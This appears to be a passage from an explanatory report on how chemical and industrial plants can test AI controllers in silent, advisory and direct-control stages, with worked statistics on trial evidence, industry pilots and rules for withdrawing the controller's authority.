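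Silent running adds no work for operators, but it produces less evidence than the number of recorded proposals suggests. If operators hold a column at 92 °C and the controller would set it to 94 °C, the controller will record the same proposal 96 times in eight hours. Those 96 records amount to one disagreement, and nobody learns from them what would have happened at 94 °C.

The people who built the controller should not be the only ones to approve its move to the next stage. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior software practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a telecoms architect, wanted one AI system to produce a program and a different one to produce the safeguards around it, because otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". A project team that checks its own controller has the same problem, and it also wants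 the project to succeed.

Another interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies, described engineers who skipped a stage by extending a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle, which was operating in a controlled environment, went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. The consultant blamed the missing tests but still thought the autonomy was worth having.

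### Why a good advisory record is not enough

A year of good results in advisory mode doesn't show that an AI system is ready for direct control, because those results come from the system and the operators together. In this invented example, the AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are bad. Operators reject 90 per cent of the bad ones and 5 per cent of the good ones.

| | Good | Bad | Share that are bad |
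|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| Rejected | 49 | 27 | 36% |
| Carried out | 921 | 3 | 0.3% |

Only 0.3 per cent of the actions that reached the plant were bad. Without the operators' check, and with nothing else changed, the figure would be 3 per cent, about nine times as high. Counting every rejection as an AI error would overstate the AI system's error rate, at 79 in 1,000 or nearly 8 per cent, because most of the rejected recommendations were good.

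To find the true rate, the plant has to record each rejected recommendation, the operator's reason and the state of the process at the time. Engineers can then test the rejected recommendations in a simulator. This can't show for certain what a rejected action would have done, and a simulator that shares the controller's errors will make bad recommendations look sound. Sometimes the operator's reason is enough to judge the rejection, for instance if a pump was out of service and the controller had no reading for it.

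The rejections are also a good test of the automatic limits that would replace the operator's check. Suppose the limits would have blocked 24 of the 27 bad recommendations that operators caught. Direct control would then let through the other 3, plus at most the 3 that operators missed, for a total of no more than 0.6 per cent of the original 1,000. A plant might accept that for small reversible moves. If the limits would have blocked only 5 of the 27, the controller isn't ready, because operators have been applying rules that nobody has written down.

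Even a complete advisory record doesn't show how the AI system performs when it has to continue from the results of its own actions. In advisory mode, operators keep the process in good condition, so the system nearly always makes its next recommendation from a familiar starting point. Under direct control, one bad action could take the plant into conditions the system has never encountered, where its next action is more likely to be bad too. Only direct control can test how the system handles such conditions, which is the main reason to begin with a few variables in a narrow range.

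### What a clean trial proves

Suppose that a controller then runs for 35 days, as long as the first trial at Yokkaichi, and makes a decision every five minutes. That is 10,080 decisions. If each has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that n decisions in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

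(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 10,080 decisions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,080, or one failure in 3,360 decisions. At 288 decisions a day, that is one failure about every 12 days. The controller may fail far less often, but the trial alone can't rule out a rate that high.

How often the controller acts does not change this result. A controller that acted every minute would make five times as many decisions in the trial, but the bound would still be one failure every 12 days. In general, a trial without failures supports a claim of at most one failure per third of the trial's length. To show that a controller fails less than once a year, a plant would need to run it for three years without a failure.

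Customers often ask for more accuracy than any trial could show. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, quotes Suresh Venkatarayalu, the technology chief of Honeywell Technologies, as saying that customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while leading AI models "could be at 85%". These are a vendor's round numbers, and the second is about general AI models, not a controller trained on one column. Taken literally, 99.9999 per cent means one error in a million decisions. Showing it would take three million decisions without an error, which is more than 28 years at one decision every five minutes.

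Researchers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that showing a very low failure rate may require more failure-free operation than is feasible. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that aviation software specialists reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. It adds that part of the confidence has to come from evidence other than safe operation. In a plant, that evidence includes the independent safety system and the limits on what the controller can do.

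The calculation also assumes that every decision is a new test. If the weather and feed stay the same for six hours and the controller responds to them in the same way, 72 decisions amount to one test. The trial then contains only 140 tests, and up to 2.1 per cent of decisions could be bad instead of 0.03 per cent. Bad decisions would still start no more than about once every 12 days, but each run of them could last six hours instead of five minutes.

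The trial gives no bound for conditions that never occurred. A controller that ran perfectly in January and February could fail on every hot day in August. Evidence from one setting carries over only partly to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles that starts with 80 per cent confidence in the software. After 200 clean test scenarios in a new setting, confidence reaches 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90 per cent, and further old evidence adds very little. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but the same caution applies when a plant wants to widen a controller's range from 2 °C to 6 °C.

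A 35-day trial can still be useful. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how aviation manages with limited evidence. A new type of airliner might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. The tests can't justify confidence in the type's whole lifetime, but they only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

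A plant can do the same by approving another month or two of narrow control after a clean trial, then reviewing the results. But the aviation argument also requires good reason from the design work to believe that the software has no serious faults, which is harder to provide for a neural network. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Bishop and colleagues consider this gradual approach inevitable for self-driving cars, even though the early claims have a real chance of being wrong. They therefore propose a way to limit the risk while there is still little evidence.

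### Plans and pilots in 2026

Evonik, which runs the COMPAS advisory system, announced a partnership with Siemens in March 2026 to develop autonomous chemical plants. Henrik Hahn, Evonik's chief digital transformation officer, told Chemical Processing that new functions would first observe or advise, then act directly within defined safety limits. Hahn prefers to test them at a major site similar to others that Evonik operates. The evidence would then be easier to reuse at those other sites, although each has different sensors and equipment wear and would still need some silent running.

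This is still a plan. Talwaria's *Siemens & Evonik Partner on Chemical Automation* lists finding pilot plants for feasibility studies among the partners' priorities. Neither account describes the test a function must pass to move from advice to control, and that test will determine how cautious the plan is.

Evonik began a separate pilot in Singapore with Imubit, which sells AI for process plants. GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) describes it as open-loop, meaning that the AI only advises, and says it focuses on how long a catalyst will last. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the companies are setting performance baselines and agreeing on how to measure the results. This is good practice because a plant that chooses its baseline after a trial can make almost any controller look successful.

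Honeywell's pilot with Borouge, a petrochemical company, has gone further, in live production at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Writing for Honeywell, Ford (2026) reports in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations by itself, with minimal oversight from operators. Ford presents this as the last step of a progression that starts with early warnings, and argues that each step provides evidence for the next.

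The published results are much less definite. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), a January announcement, says the pilot indicates "the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, reduce downtime by 20 per cent and cut operating costs by up to 15 per cent. These are estimates, and the announcement does not explain how the companies calculated them. In June, Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition, a product based on the work, which it said had predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. It's hard to know how useful that is without the number of false predictions. Borouge was still assessing whether to use the technology more widely.

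The extent of the product's authority is also unclear. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, a Honeywell manager says the product can make changes the user has approved, and that users can pause it and review its proposed actions. That sounds like consent, level 5 on the ten-level scale, while Ford describes direct control. The pilot may have allowed more authority than the product normally has, or customers may be able to choose the level.

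Abnormal situations are an unusual place to start direct control, because they are rare and a mistake can be serious. If a unit has two a week, a 35-day trial will include ten. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, that result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Honeywell and Borouge could greatly strengthen their case by publishing how many situations the agent handled, how many it got wrong and how often operators stepped in.

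Honeywell Technologies is more cautious with Forge Cognition, its AI platform for buildings. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and that the company has not yet enabled the autonomous mode. Venkatarayalu expects people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch to autonomous mode.

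In the meantime, operators can open each alarm that the system has classified and mark whether they agree. This gives the plant the record of disagreements it needs, but the overall rate of agreement could be misleading. Venkatarayalu estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of the security system's alarms were false at Nvidia's headquarters, where Honeywell tested the platform. By that estimate, a program that dismissed every alarm would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, so it is more important to know how many real alarms the system dismisses.

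The practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed mostly expected people to move from approving each action to supervising. The underwater vehicle consultant wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. But some organisations have no such plan. A bank required human approval for all its AI systems, and national law forbids a defence company from removing people from lethal decisions. Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that an AI system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and oversee it, and that more autonomy is not inherently better. Their interviewees build software, so the interviews are better evidence of how engineers think about authority than of what plant operators will accept.

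### When to take authority back

Before each stage begins, plant staff should agree on the conditions for withdrawing the controller's authority, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason to continue. CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

Some events should end direct control immediately, such as an action that pushes the plant to a safety trip. Small mistakes are harder to judge, since even a good controller will make a few. If the plant can tolerate one bad action in 5,000, a controller at that limit would average 1.7 bad actions in 30 days. The table shows how likely a controller would be to lose authority in a given month under two possible rules, if mistakes are independent.

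| Rule | Controller with 1 bad action in 5,000 | Controller with 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw after 2 bad actions | 52% | 99.8% |
| Withdraw after 5 bad actions | 3% | 93% |

The stricter rule would stop an acceptable controller about every other month, and people would soon ignore it. The second rule is much more practical, but it needs an exception for mistakes that share a cause, because one faulty sensor could produce five bad actions in 25 minutes.

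How far the controller should go back depends on what caused the problem. After a sensor fault, the fallback can run the process until somebody repairs the sensor, and then the controller can resume at the same stage. If the controller made poor decisions with an unfamiliar feed, it could return to advisory mode for that feed only. If its model is wrong, it should go back to simulation. A retrained model should repeat at least silent running and a short advisory phase, even if nothing went wrong, because the old version's record is only partial evidence of how the new one will perform.

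Withdrawing authority should also be easier than granting it. One operator on a night shift should be able to withdraw it alone, while restoring it can wait for the engineers.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that deploying a system whose safety is still uncertain can be tolerable if feedback afterwards quickly reduces the uncertainty. By that standard, a plant that extends a controller's authority but doesn't review the controller's mistakes is taking the risk without the feedback that could make it tolerable.

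### Stopping at advice permanently

Some decisions should probably stay in advisory mode permanently. A plant that changes from one product to another once a week makes 52 changeover decisions a year. Even after three years of perfect recommendations, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the error rate would be about 1.9 per cent. Spending two minutes checking each recommendation would take less than two hours a year, and one mistake could spoil a tank of product. The plant would gain almost nothing from direct control and would have little evidence that it was safe.

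CISA advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The AI's recommendations can instead go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. People use "in the loop" to mean either that a human approves every action or that a human supervises. A Yokogawa consultant told Chemical Processing that AI control still needs a human in the loop, but the company's controller at Yokkaichi moves valves without anyone's approval, so the consultant presumably meant supervision.

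The case for permanent advice depends on operators actually checking it, which is far more likely once a week than every five minutes.

### When the advisory phase lasts too long

Google's operators found that carrying out recommendations took too much effort, and a long trial adds to that burden. Checking 288 recommendations a day for 90 days, at two minutes each, takes 864 hours. Operators may already be short of time. Vimal Kapur, the chief executive of Honeywell Technologies, argues that people in refineries and data centres can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Kapur has a commercial interest, since his company sells AI to these operators, but if he is even partly right, extra recommendations will make the shortage worse.

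Tired operators also spoil the evidence. Here is the earlier example again, with a second group who have mostly stopped checking.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Attentive operators | Tired operators |
|---|---|---|
| Good ones rejected | 49 of 970 | 10 of 970 |
| Bad ones rejected | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 98% |
| Bad actions carried out | 3 | 18 |

The AI system is equally good in both columns. A manager who used the acceptance rate to judge whether the system was ready for direct control would think it had improved, even though six times as many bad actions were reaching the plant.

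One solution is to let the controller run silently and ask operators to judge 20 randomly chosen proposals a day. This takes them 40 minutes a day instead of 9.6 hours. After 35 days, they will have made 700 judgements, enough to measure an error rate of 3 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points if they judge correctly. A sample this size can reveal that a controller is not ready without taking much of the operators' time, but it is far too small to show that fewer than one decision in 7,500 is bad, the standard that direct control had to meet in the earlier example with a €50,000 loss.

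The advisory phase should therefore have an end date. On that date, the plant can give the controller a narrow range to control directly, ask operators about fewer and more important decisions, or switch the system off. If the plant extends the phase instead, operators keep doing the extra work while their checks become less reliable. Extending it is still attractive because nobody has to take responsibility for a decision.
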